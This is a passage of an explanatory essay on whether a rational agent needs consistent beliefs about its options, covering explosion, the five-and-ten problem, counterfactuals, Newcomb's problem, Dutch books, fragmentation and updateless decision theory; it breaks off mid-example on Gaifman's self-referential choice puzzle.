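# Must a rational agent have consistent beliefs about the consequences of its actions?

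## What an inconsistent theory of an action's consequences is

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among its options. Most decision theorists start from the broad idea that the agent should work out what would follow from each option, put a value on each result, and take the option whose result is worth most. An agent that does this needs beliefs about options it will never take, because it takes only one. But if its beliefs about itself are good enough, they include a belief about which option it will take, and supposing that it takes a different one contradicts that belief.

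People disagree about whether that contradiction is a fault in the agent. One could require a rational agent to keep its account of every option free of contradiction, and then ask whether an agent that knows itself could comply. One could also accept the contradictions and look for a sensible way to choose despite them. Researchers have worked on the problem in decision theory, epistemology (the theory of knowledge and rational belief), mathematical logic, and agent foundations, a younger field which studies reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

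### Theories, contradictions and explosion

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of statements together with everything that follows from them. Just two statements, "this note is worth $5" and "that note is worth $10", generate a theory that includes "that note is worth more than this one". A set of statements is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, where a contradiction is a statement together with its denial. Consistency is a weaker property than truth, since a novel can be consistent even if everything in it is false.

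In classical logic, a single contradiction ruins the whole theory. Suppose that a theory contains both "I take the $10 note" and "I do not take the $10 note". Pick any other statement, however silly. Three lines suffice to derive it:

1. I take the $10 note, or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from "I take the $10 note", since an "or" statement is true if either side is.)
2. I do not take the $10 note. (The theory contains this already.)
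3. The moon is made of cheese. (Line 2 removes one side of line 1, so the other side must hold.)

The same three lines, with a different statement substituted, yield "the moon is not made of cheese". Logicians call the rule that every statement follows from a contradiction *explosion*. Under this rule, an inconsistent theory of an action's consequences implies every possible outcome, so an agent can't learn from it how the action would turn out.

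The theory of an option consists of the agent's background beliefs, the supposition "I take this option" (call it A), and everything that follows from them together. The background beliefs are everything the agent accepts before it supposes A, including what it knows about itself. The theory is inconsistent exactly when the background beliefs entail "not A". If they entail "not A", adding A produces a contradiction. Conversely, if adding A leads to a contradiction, the background beliefs alone prove that A is false, by *reductio ad absurdum*.

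So an agent may have an inconsistent theory of an option simply because its beliefs imply that it will not take that option, not because it is confused.

### Two conditionals that look like rivals

Beliefs about consequences usually take the form "if I do A, then X". The simplest reading of such a sentence is the material conditional, on which "if A then X" means no more than "either not A, or X". The reading is ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces it to Philo of Megara, who held that a conditional is true exactly when it is not the case that its first part is true and its second part false, and finds the same definition at the core of Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879. It has an odd result when A is false:

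| A | X | if A then X | if A then not X |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Both conditionals are true in the last two rows, so "if I do A, X" and "if I do A, not X" do not contradict each other. Together they imply that I do not do A.

Logicians once disagreed about whether two conditionals with the same "if" part and opposite "then" parts can both hold. In Lewis Carroll's *A Logical Puzzle* (1894), Nemo and Outis argue from two premises. The first is that if A is true, B is true. The second is that if C is true, then if A is true B is not true. Nemo concludes that C cannot be true, because it would give us two conflicting conditionals. Outis answers that the two conditionals "can be true together, in which case A cannot be true", so we can conclude only that C and A are not both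 true. He settles it by listing the eight combinations of truth and falsity for A, B and C. The first premise excludes two of them and the second excludes one. Five remain, and C is true in two of those. Carroll was corresponding with about a dozen logicians and found them evenly split. Zucchi recounts in *The three barbers revisited* that W. E. Johnson replied within months that the material conditional resolves the paradox, and that Bertrand Russell made the same claim in 1903.

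Outis's reasoning also applies to an agent weighing its options. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) considered an agent that proves both that a possible action would get it $1,000 and that the same action would get it $2,000. From these the agent can prove that the action implies a contradiction. A reader objected that this is harmless because it is an ordinary proof that the agent does not take the action. Nesov agreed that it is such a proof, but replied that once the agent has it, then for any payoff, the agent can prove that the action would bring that payoff. The agent's background beliefs are still consistent, but it can no longer use them to evaluate that action.

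### Five dollars or ten

An agent can get into this position even when its choice is simple. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its own environment, describes the five-and-ten problem. A $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table. The agent may take one of them and cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10.

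Now suppose the agent knows that it always takes the larger sum when nothing else is at stake, and infers that it will take the $10. This belief is true and consistent with its other beliefs. To compare its options, the agent then supposes "I take the $5". Since it may take only one note, it follows that it does not take the $10, which contradicts its belief that it will. The theory of taking the $5 is therefore inconsistent. By explosion, it contains the expected "I end up with $5", but also "I end up with nothing" and "I end up with a million dollars".

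If an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note knows enough about itself, one of the two scenarios becomes inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant ask how, in that case, to formalize the thought that taking the $10 leads to good consequences and taking the $5 to bad ones. Failing that, they ask how real agents manage to take the $10 anyway. Part of what interests them is that hardly anyone is paralysed by such a choice. The problem is more serious than the example suggests, because an agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its options can, under some designs, be led to take the $5.

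One might hope to escape by giving up all-or-nothing beliefs in favour of credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The usual way to evaluate an option is then to condition on it: the agent asks how probable each result is given that it takes the option. The formula for the probability of a result X given an option A is

P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it will not take the $5, its credence in A is 0. Its credence in "X and A" cannot be higher, so it is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an expected-utility calculation (an average of the values of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) therefore fails for every option the agent knows it will not take.

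In the probabilistic version the agent gets no answer about the $5, unlike in the logical version, where explosion lets it derive every answer. The probabilistic version also has an apparent remedy that the logical version lacks. The agent can keep a small credence, say 0.001, that it takes the $5, and be sure that it ends up with $5 if it does. The formula then gives 0.001/0.001, which is 1, the right answer. This does not show that a rational agent is entitled to doubt what it will do when its other beliefs settle the matter.

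### Three things one might demand

Saying that a rational agent must be "consistent" can mean that its background beliefs are consistent, that the theory of each of its options is consistent, or that its preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea has inconsistent preferences, whatever he believes about drinks.

The standard formal theory represents beliefs and preferences separately. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Probabilities represent his beliefs about the egg, and utilities represent how much he values each result. In Shaffer's version, the egg is equally likely to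 be good or bad. Breaking it into the bowl has a utility of 6 if it is good (a six-egg omelette) and 1 if it is bad (no omelette, and five good eggs lost), so its expected utility is 3.5. The other two acts have the same expected utility, so the cook may choose any of the three.

The cook assigns probabilities only to the state of the egg, not to what the cook will do. When a model includes only beliefs about the world outside the agent, the theory of each option can't become inconsistent, so the second demand need not be stated separately from the first. The second demand needs its own statement once the agent also has beliefs about its own conduct.

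If even one option has a consistent theory, the agent's background beliefs are consistent, since they are part of that theory. But consistent background beliefs do not guarantee a consistent theory of every option. If they entail which of ten exclusive options the agent takes, its theories of the other nine are inconsistent. The $5 agent has consistent background beliefs but not a consistent theory of every option, and there is nothing wrong with its preferences. Preferences will matter below only where they help determine what the agent knows it will do.

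### Why an agent needs counterfactuals

The natural reply is that the agent has used the wrong "if". When it wonders about the $5, it needs a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if it took the $5, meant to be informative even if it doesn't take it. The sentence "either I do not take the $5, or I end up with nothing" is uninformative because it is true simply because the agent does not take the $5.

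The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. Anna Salamon's 2009 post *Decision theory* gives an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. "If it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true as material conditionals, because the butter was never heated. As a counterfactual, the second is false.

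An agent cannot choose between actions without such judgments. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, observes that an action nobody performs has no consequences. Only the action you perform has any, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst. To compare options, one has to ask what each *would* bring about. Shaffer calls the required statements deliberative counterfactuals. Each cell of the cook's table depends on one, for example that if he were to break the egg into the bowl, and the egg were bad, he would lose the other five. Causal decision theory uses these counterfactuals explicitly. Soares and Fallenstein, who describe it as the modern academic standard, explain that an agent following it evaluates what would happen if it took each action.

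On the most popular account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which its first part holds. In the nearest worlds where the agent takes the $5, the notes have the values they have here and the agent ends up $5 richer. The theory of the option, as defined above, never comes into it, and neither does explosion. (If the "if" part is logically impossible there are no such worlds, and on Lewis's version every counterfactual that begins with it counts as true, which brings the old trouble back.)

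Using a counterfactual requires deciding which facts to hold fixed. Goodman raised this difficulty with the example of a match that was never struck. We say it would have lit if struck, because we hold fixed that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. But we must not hold fixed the fact that it did not light. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still obtain if the match were struck, but saw that this was circular, because identifying those facts requires another counterfactual. The agent with the two notes faces the same difficulty when it considers taking the $5 note. It should keep "this note is worth $5" and drop "I end up with $10". But if it also keeps "I always take the larger sum", it will have to conclude that $5 is somehow the larger sum, or that its arithmetic has failed. Using a counterfactual is therefore an improvement, but it leaves open which beliefs the agent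 should keep.

Hájek and Shaffer raise more radical doubts. Hájek thinks that most detailed counterfactuals about consequences are not true, because chance or the vagueness of the supposition leaves the outcome open. For example, if you had gone to the pub and somebody there had tossed a coin, there is no fact about how it would have landed. This is a serious problem for anyone who appeals to the total consequences of an act until the end of history, but much less of a problem for claims like "I would end up with $5". Shaffer argues that a set of proofs by Lewis refuted the most plausible proposal for assigning probabilities to deliberative counterfactuals, and that no coherent method is known. If he is right, decision theorists still need to find one.

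Nesov's post contains a partial defence of the material conditional. An agent that has not worked out its own choice cannot prove "if I take the $5, I get a million" from the falsity of the "if" part, because it does not know that the "if" part is false. It has to prove anything about the $5 from the facts about the notes. Its conclusions then look like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although all but one of them describe things that never happen. They look this way only because the agent does not know its choice. Nesov's follow-up post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, prompted a discussion of what happens once an agent knows its choice. An agent that knows it takes option 2 can prove that option 1 pays 100,000, even if the true payoff is 1,000.

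### Newcomb's problem

Much of the argument about what to hold fixed concerns one puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, that box contains $1 million. Otherwise, the opaque box is empty.

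Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever the opaque box contains. Causal decision theorists therefore recommend taking both, by the principle of dominance, because your choice now cannot alter what is in the box. But conditioning on your choice favors taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take one box can expect $990,000 on average, while those who take both can expect $11,000. When supposing that you choose otherwise, causal decision theorists hold the contents of the box fixed, while the other side lets them vary with the choice.

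Suppose that the predictor never errs, that you know this, and that both boxes are transparent. You see the million. It follows from what you know that you will take only one box, so your theory of taking both is inconsistent. You can infer this without any insight into your own character, and nothing prevents you from reaching for the second box.

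## Whether consistency can be required of an agent

The agent who sees the million through the glass has an inconsistent theory of taking both boxes. Whether that is a defect depends on why an agent should be consistent. Defenders of consistency usually say that inconsistent beliefs are useless for guiding action, that they expose the agent to a guaranteed loss, or that they are irrational in themselves. Most of these philosophers had ordinary beliefs in mind, such as beliefs about streets, lotteries or the weather. Their arguments often fail when applied to an agent's theory of an option it will not take.

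### Guidance

The simplest argument for requiring consistency is that an agent needs a consistent theory of every option it compares in order to choose sensibly. The agent uses its theory of each option to work out what would happen if it took that option. An inconsistent theory entails every claim (the principle of explosion), so the agent can't use it to do this. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives a general version of this argument as one source of the common view that inconsistent beliefs are irrational.

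But people with inconsistent beliefs get along quite well. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis offers himself as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that a nearby railroad ran north to south, and that the two were parallel, each to within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet he did not go on to believe everything.

His explanation is that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that he relied on different fragments in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never reasoned from a mixture of them, so no contradiction followed from the premises he was using. But the first fragment implies that the railroad runs roughly east-west, and the second that the street runs roughly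 north-south, so his opinion about either could depend on which fragment he was using.

Lewis was arguing against logicians who block explosion by weakening the rules of inference. He thought that this would not explain his own case. Even a very cautious logic allows one to join three separate statements with "and", but he never believed the blatant contradiction that results from joining these three, because he never put them together.

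Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this view into a decision theory. In their example, two people look for an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One finds the answer and the other gives up. Elga and Rayo say that both possess the information, but only one has access to it for solving the puzzle. They represent such a person by a table that lists types of situation and the credences available in each. On their theory, she should maximize expected utility using the credences listed for her situation. They credit the underlying idea to Robert Stalnaker, who held that all of someone's actions can be rational, each guided by a coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all.

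A fragmented agent would have no trouble choosing between the $5 and $10 notes. It could keep "I will take the $10" in the fragment it uses to predict its own movements, and "this note is worth $5, that one is worth $10" in the fragment it uses to choose. When it considers taking the $5, the prediction is not active, so it concludes that it would end up with $5. Its theory of taking the $5 is still inconsistent, because that theory draws on *all* its background beliefs, but the agent never uses the whole theory.

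Defenders of the guidance argument can reply that fragmentation only shifts the consistency requirement from the agent's beliefs as a whole to each fragment. In Elga and Rayo's theory, the credences in each row are fully coherent, and Lewis was inclined to think that classical logic holds without restriction inside each fragment. Neither describes an agent who gets useful advice from an inconsistent fragment. So a narrower version of the argument survives, which requires the beliefs an agent uses to assess an option to be consistent with its taking that option. This is a much weaker requirement than that the theory of the option be consistent.

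Fragmentation is also a less comfortable answer for the agent with the two notes than for Lewis. Lewis found his mistake once he put his beliefs together, and he concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast-southwest. The agent has no mistake to correct. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their minds more unified. If the agent did this completely, its table would have only one row, which would contain "I will take the $10", and it would again have no consistent beliefs with which to assess the $5.

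Johnston goes further than the fragmentation theorists. She thinks it is sometimes better to draw on inconsistent beliefs than to use only a consistent part of them. One of her examples, from Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has just resolved for the fourth time to quit. His record suggests that he will smoke again, but whether he does is up to him. He risks losing the sense that he can control what he does if he looks at himself only as an observer would, but if he ignores his record, he risks overconfidence and may not use the help available to him. The example is persuasive as a case in which a person needs both points of view, but it does not show that he needs to reason from both at the same time. A smoker who thinks a relapse quite likely can plan against it without contradicting himself.

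### Sure losses

The best-known argument that credences should be coherent is about betting. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, necessary truths get 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each. Coherence is to credences roughly what consistency is to statements. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that someone whose betting prices break the axioms will accept every bet in some Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, that someone with coherent credences who bets at the matching prices will never accept all the bets in a Dutch book. If it is irrational to be open to a guaranteed loss, it seems irrational to have incoherent credences.

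To apply this to options, suppose an agent is considering an action A. Given that it does A, its credence in some result X is 0.7, and its credence in not-X is also 0.7. These should add up to 1. A bookmaker offers it two tickets for $0.70 each. One pays $1 if X, and the other pays $1 if not-X. If the agent does not do A, the bookmaker refunds both tickets.

| | Agent does A, and X | Agent does A, and not X | Agent does not do A |
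|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on X | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | 0 |
| Ticket on not-X | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | 0 |
| Both tickets | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | 0 |

The agent pays $1.40 for tickets that return $1. This is not yet a Dutch book, because the agent loses only if it does A, and it can do something else instead.

The bookmaker can sometimes guarantee a loss by adding a third ticket, which pays $0.20 if the agent does A. Suppose the agent's credence that it will do A is 0.1, so it is willing to pay $0.02 for this ticket. If it does A, it makes $0.18 on the third ticket and loses $0.40 on the other two, for a total loss of $0.22. If it does not do A, it loses $0.02, so it loses either way. This works for any credence in A above 0, provided that the third ticket is small enough (and that the agent is willing to bet on its own conduct, which is open to dispute). It does not work if the agent's credence in A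 is 0, because the agent then pays nothing for the third ticket and breaks even if it does not do A.

The Dutch book argument therefore applies only to the options the agent thinks it might take. The options the agent is certain it will not take are exactly the ones whose theories are inconsistent.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, thinks that the argument is unsound even for ordinary credences. The bookmaker assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.7 in X will pay $0.70 for a $1 ticket on X. Hedden says that we should instead work out what the ticket is worth to the agent in the same way as for any other action, by weighting each result by the agent's credence in it. If the price is c dollars, the agent gains 1 − c if X and loses c if not. With a credence of 0.7 in each, the expected gain is

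0.7 × (1 − c) − 0.7 × c = 0.7 − 1.4c,

which is positive only if c is less than 0.5. This agent will pay at most $0.50 for each ticket. At that price the two tickets cost $1 and return $1, and the bookmaker makes nothing.

On Hedden's account, the agent's fair price for a $1 ticket on X is its credence in X divided by the sum of its credences in X and in not-X. This price equals its credence in X only if the sum is 1. A defender of the Dutch book argument has to assume that the sum is 1, but that is one of the things the argument was supposed to establish, so the argument is circular.

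Hedden also constructs incoherent credences that no bookmaker can exploit. The agent considers three possibilities, with a credence of 0.7 in the first and 0 in each of the other two. It has a credence of 0.8 that either the first or the second obtains, 0.8 that either the first or the third obtains, and 0.9 that one of the three obtains. Every statement that is true in the first possibility has a positive credence, and its denial has a credence of 0. The agent therefore sees no chance of winning a bet that loses money in the first possibility, and refuses it. Since it never accepts a bet that loses in that possibility, it never accepts a set of bets that loses in all three.

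One reply to Hedden is that a credence is a disposition to bet, or a license to do so, at the corresponding price. On that view, the agent he describes does not have credences of 0.7. Hedden rejects this because he sees no reason why credences should govern bets in one way and all other actions in another. David Christensen defends the Dutch book argument differently, as a way of revealing that the agent values the same thing inconsistently, even if no bookmaker ever offers the bets. Hedden says that his objection applies to that version too.

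But Hedden himself sketches an argument that avoids bookmakers and applies better to an agent's options. He imagines an agent considering three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The agent has a credence of 0.2 in each, but a credence of 0.8 that either the second or the third is true. An act is worth 3 if the first is true and −1 otherwise. If the agent considers the three possibilities separately, the act has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the agent should do it. If the agent groups the last two together, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the agent should not do it.

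The agent with credences of 0.7 in X and 0.7 in not-X, given A, is in a similar position. Suppose that A brings it $10 whether or not X. It values A at $10 if it is certain of that payoff, but at $7 + $7 = $14 if it considers X and not-X separately. In the second case, it will turn down $12 from another option to do A. If both credences were 0.3 instead, it would value A at $6 when it considered them separately, and would take another option worth $8. Its incoherence would then cost it $2 because it did not do A, so mistakes about an option can cost the agent money even if it never takes that option. This argument therefore covers cases that the bookmaker argument does not, provided that the agent has credences about what would happen if it did A. The usual formula for conditional credences does not supply any if its credence in A is 0.

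### Consistency for its own sake

It may be a mistake to look for harm, since many philosophers think there is something irrational about believing both that it is raining and that it is not, even if nobody suffers for it. They disagree about exactly what rationality requires. Reisner (2006), in *Anchoring Diachronic Rationality*, explains the dispute with a simple case. Suppose you believe that today is Tuesday, and that if it is Tuesday, you are in Belgium. The question is whether you are required to believe that you are in Belgium.

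Suppose you believe that today is Tuesday, and that if it is Tuesday, you are in Belgium. If the requirement has *narrow scope*, rationality requires you to believe that you are in Belgium, given those two beliefs. But you may have plenty of evidence that today is Wednesday, and then it seems odd that you should be required to draw conclusions from its being Tuesday. John Broome thinks that many requirements of rationality have *wide scope* instead, meaning that they forbid combinations of attitudes. Here, a wide-scope requirement forbids holding the first two beliefs while lacking the third. You satisfy it equally well by concluding that you are in Belgium or by giving up the belief that it is Tuesday.

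Niko Kolodny takes requirements to govern the process of changing one's mind. Reisner explains that such requirements have to be narrow, because they have to specify which belief to have next. But then it is hard to see why you should obey them. Suppose you believe, for no reason, both that John Travolta is President and that if he is, the moon is made of green cheese. A narrow requirement would require you to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Two baseless beliefs can hardly give you a reason for a third, and Kolodny concludes that there is no reason to be rational.

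Wide-scope requirements avoid this problem, but Reisner points out that they give no guidance. Someone with nothing else to go on who notices that her beliefs conflict learns only that she must resolve the conflict somehow. She is like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. Reisner considers letting her roll a die or take the first solution that comes to mind, but notes that these methods are very different in kind from a requirement of consistency.

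The agent with the two notes violates neither kind of requirement. Both concern what the agent believes, and it only supposes that it takes the $5, to see what would follow. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they argue by *reductio*, and nobody thinks them irrational for it. To find fault with the agent, one would need a separate requirement, for example that it should not be certain it will reject an option while it is still comparing that option with others. If this requirement has wide scope, the agent can comply by giving up its certainty about itself or by removing the $5 from the comparison, which would leave it nothing to compare the $10 with.

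The obvious explanation of what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs in general is that at least one of them must be false. Hedden does not find this compelling, because if you also believe everything that follows from your inconsistent beliefs, you are guaranteed at least one true belief as well, which is good. This reply is weaker than it looks, because anybody who believes everything that follows from his beliefs will believe that either it is raining or it is not, and so will have a true belief whether or not he is consistent. Inconsistency adds only the guarantee of a false one. Hedden's own view is that consistency is a requirement we accept without argument because it is so plausible.

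The preface paradox, which D. C. Makinson published in 1965, makes it less plausible that rationality requires consistent beliefs. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. But she also knows that she is fallible and that books like hers contain mistakes, so she believes at least one of the statements is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to see which of them she should give up, and she would be less reasonable if she thought her book perfect.

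Henry Kyburg had described a similar case in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* presents it with a lottery of 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99. Then it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that not every ticket will lose. If it is always rational to join one's rational beliefs with "and", it is rational to believe a contradiction. Kyburg denied that joining them is always rational. On his view, a rational person may have beliefs that cannot all be true, but may not believe any single statement that cannot be true.

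The encyclopedia raises two difficulties for Kyburg. The first is that if jointly inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, it is unclear why philosophers try to solve paradoxes, which are sets of plausible statements that cannot all be true. Kyburg might answer that inconsistency matters more when it involves fewer statements, so it is tolerable across a whole book but not in a set of four. The second involves a logic student who must pick 100 truths from a list that contains only necessary truths and contradictions. He believes each of his answers but modestly thinks that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, he believes a contradiction, since the only falsehoods on the list are contradictions. If none is wrong, his belief that at least one is wrong is itself a contradiction, because it denies a necessary truth. Either way he believes a single statement that cannot be true, which Kyburg wanted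 to rule out.

The author's credences, however, can be coherent. If her book contains 300 independent statements and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so she should be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. The preface paradox is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that all-or-nothing beliefs must be consistent, but not to the claim that credences must be coherent.

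The author's case also does little to defend an agent with an inconsistent theory of an option. Her conflict involves 301 beliefs, and if she gave up any one of them, the rest could all be true. She can use a page or a chapter of her book without meeting a contradiction. In the agent's theory of taking the $5, the conflict is between just two claims, "I take the $5" and "I take the $10". If Kyburg is right that inconsistency is worse in small sets, this is close to the worst case. An agent that has to plan also can't easily give up the principle that one may combine one's beliefs, because to work out what it would have after taking the $5, it must combine what it supposes with what it believes about the notes.

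An agent also needs much more than consistency from its theory of an option. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue that the most popular accounts of coherence, which appeal to wide-scope requirements or guaranteed failures, do not distinguish attitudes that fit together from unrelated ones. They propose an account based on support instead. "I take the $5" is consistent with "Paris is in France", but an agent who believed only these two things would not know how rich it was going to be.

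### Whether anyone could comply

Consistency may be too much to ask of an agent, even if it is desirable. One can check a finite set of simple statements with a truth table, as Carroll's Outis did for three statements by going through eight combinations of truth values. Each additional statement doubles the number of combinations, so a table for n independent statements has 2ⁿ lines. A machine that had checked a billion lines every second since the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, would have finished a table for 88 statements, but not one for 89. A machine a trillion times faster would have reached 128 statements, which is still far fewer than the number of beliefs a person has.

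There are often quicker methods than writing out the whole table. But truth tables handle only statements built with words like "not", "and" and "or". For statements that also involve "all" and "some", Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can determine in every case whether a statement is logically valid. It follows that no such method can determine in every case whether a set of statements is consistent. If the set is inconsistent, a patient search through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction. If it is consistent, the search may go on forever, and at no point will the searcher know that there is nothing to find. (By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, an agent that reasons by proof in a strong enough system cannot even prove its own system consistent, unless the system is inconsistent.)

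Even experts can fail to notice an inconsistency. Frege understood his own logical system as well as anyone could, but did not realize that it entailed a contradiction until Russell wrote to tell him. Elga and Rayo use him as an example of someone who was logically competent but not *logically omniscient*, meaning that he did not know every logical truth.

The standard theory of credence does not allow for such people, because coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, agrees that this seems wrong, but warns that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we do not directly observe that people's credences fall short. We observe people saying they don't know the 12th digit of pi, complaining to a cashier after miscounting their change, or making stupid moves at chess. A theory of credence has to account for this behavior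 somehow.

Elga and Rayo show that, for a single set of credences, requiring people to avoid only *obvious* inconsistencies is unstable. We can surely ask someone not to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But suppose that A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on for a hundred steps until we reach Z. If her credences respect each step, then her credence in each claim is at least as high as her credence in the one before. Her credence in Z is therefore at least as high as her credence in A, even if the entailment from A to Z is a difficult theorem. So anyone who respects every obvious entailment also respects every entailment that can be reached by obvious steps.

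Elga and Rayo's solution is to spread the obvious steps over different fragments, so that each becomes available when the person attends to the statements it involves. In their example, Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about whether it is sunny and windy is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson at first thinks that it might well be true. He then works through its parts one at a time, ruling out some possibilities at each step, until he gives the sentence a probability of 0 and declines the bet. Elga and Rayo do not regard his initial credence as irrational, but they do expect him to think when thinking is worth the trouble.

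The difficulty of checking consistency does not by itself refute the requirement, because an agent can be consistent without being able to check that it is. Someone who believed only truths would be consistent without ever having checked. But a requirement that an agent can satisfy only by luck is of little use to an agent trying to satisfy it. An agent's theories of its options vary in how hard they are to check. If the agent explicitly believes that it will take the $10, it can easily see that this contradicts taking the $5. If its choice follows from its other beliefs only by a long calculation, it may not know which of its theories are inconsistent. It can then still compare its options as if all the theories were consistent, often successfully.

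### Coming close

A natural reply is that consistency is an ideal we cannot reach but should get as near to as we can, just as a sensible person tries to be more honest without expecting to be perfectly honest. This reply needs support, because getting nearer to an ideal is not always an improvement; half a bridge, for example, is no better than none.

Julia Staffel has argued that an agent with incoherent credences benefits from making them more coherent, if it does so in the right way. For example, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in X and 0.7 in not-X and, contrary to Hedden, pays prices equal to its credences. A bookmaker can take $0.40 from it by selling it a $1 bet on each. If the agent lowers both credences to 0.55, the bookmaker can take only $0.10.

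The agent also becomes more accurate. A common way to score accuracy is to add up the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. Credences of 0.7 and 0.7 score 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, whichever of X and not-X is true. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.52, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50. The agent can make each of these improvements without knowing whether X is true. James Joyce has used scores of this kind to argue that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that do better. Hedden mentions the argument but does not find it convincing.

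An agent that becomes coherent may become less accurate, depending on how it changes its credences. Suppose the agent leaves its credence in not-X at 0.7 and lowers its credence in X from 0.7 to 0.3. Its credences are now coherent. If X is false, its score improves from 0.58 to 0.18, but if X is true, its score worsens from 0.58 to 0.98.

Coming close to consistency is harder to make sense of for theories made up of all-or-nothing statements. By the principle of explosion, a single contradiction implies every statement, so an agent that removed ninety-nine of a hundred contradictions would still have the same theory. We could say it had made progress only if we measured inconsistency by something other than what follows from the theory.

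### Consistency with one's earlier beliefs

An agent can also do badly by relying on consistent beliefs that it never tests. Suppose an agent starts out convinced that $10 notes are covered in poison. Its credences are perfectly coherent, and it acts on them exactly as decision theory recommends. Whenever it has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, it takes the $5, so it never learns that the $10 note is harmless. Coherence does not improve a bad *prior*, which is the set of credences an agent holds before it has any evidence. An agent that was a little less certain, and that valued finding out, would try the $10 note once and end up much better off, even though its credences would be no more coherent.

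The problem becomes worse if the agent must also act consistently with its prior after it has learned more. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, an agent acts on whatever policy would have looked best from its earlier point of view. The aim is to do as well as an agent that could commit in advance. In some versions, the earlier point of view includes the agent's credences about mathematics as well as about the world.

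Suppose such an agent begins with a credence of 0.9 that a certain large number is prime. A reliable predictor will pay it $10 if the number is prime, but only if the agent would have paid $50 had the number not been prime. At the agent's original credence, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 = $4, so it is the better policy. The agent then factors the number, sees that it is not prime, and pays the $50 even though it knows its original credence was wrong. If it was badly wrong about numbers in general, it may go on paying in case after case, because learning more mathematics does not change the credences that determine its policy.

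Defenders of the theory can look for a prior that would keep the agent from making such commitments until it knew enough to judge them. They can also let the agent make its commitments once it has learned the basic facts about the world, though it is unclear how much it must learn first. A more conventional agent would commit itself now, based on everything it now knows. If it refuses to pay the $50, its credences may still be coherent at every moment, before and after it factors the number, and it disagrees only with its earlier self, which knew less arithmetic.

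## Choices that refer to themselves, and predicting one's own choice

The agent with the $5 and $10 notes has an inconsistent theory of taking the $5 only because it believes that it will take the $10. If its beliefs left its choice open, each of its theories could be consistent. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, thinks there is a reason, independent of this problem, why an agent that is still deciding should not predict its decision. He draws it from puzzles in which the value of an option depends on how the agent comes to choose it.

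### The irrational man

Mr Z. offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take the left box or both. Before Adam chooses, Mr Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Mr Z. is honest, knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly, so Adam sees no point in trying to fool him.

1. Without the promise, taking both boxes is rational, because $20 is more than $10. Adam therefore thinks of taking only the left box, as the irrational thing to do, and expects $110.
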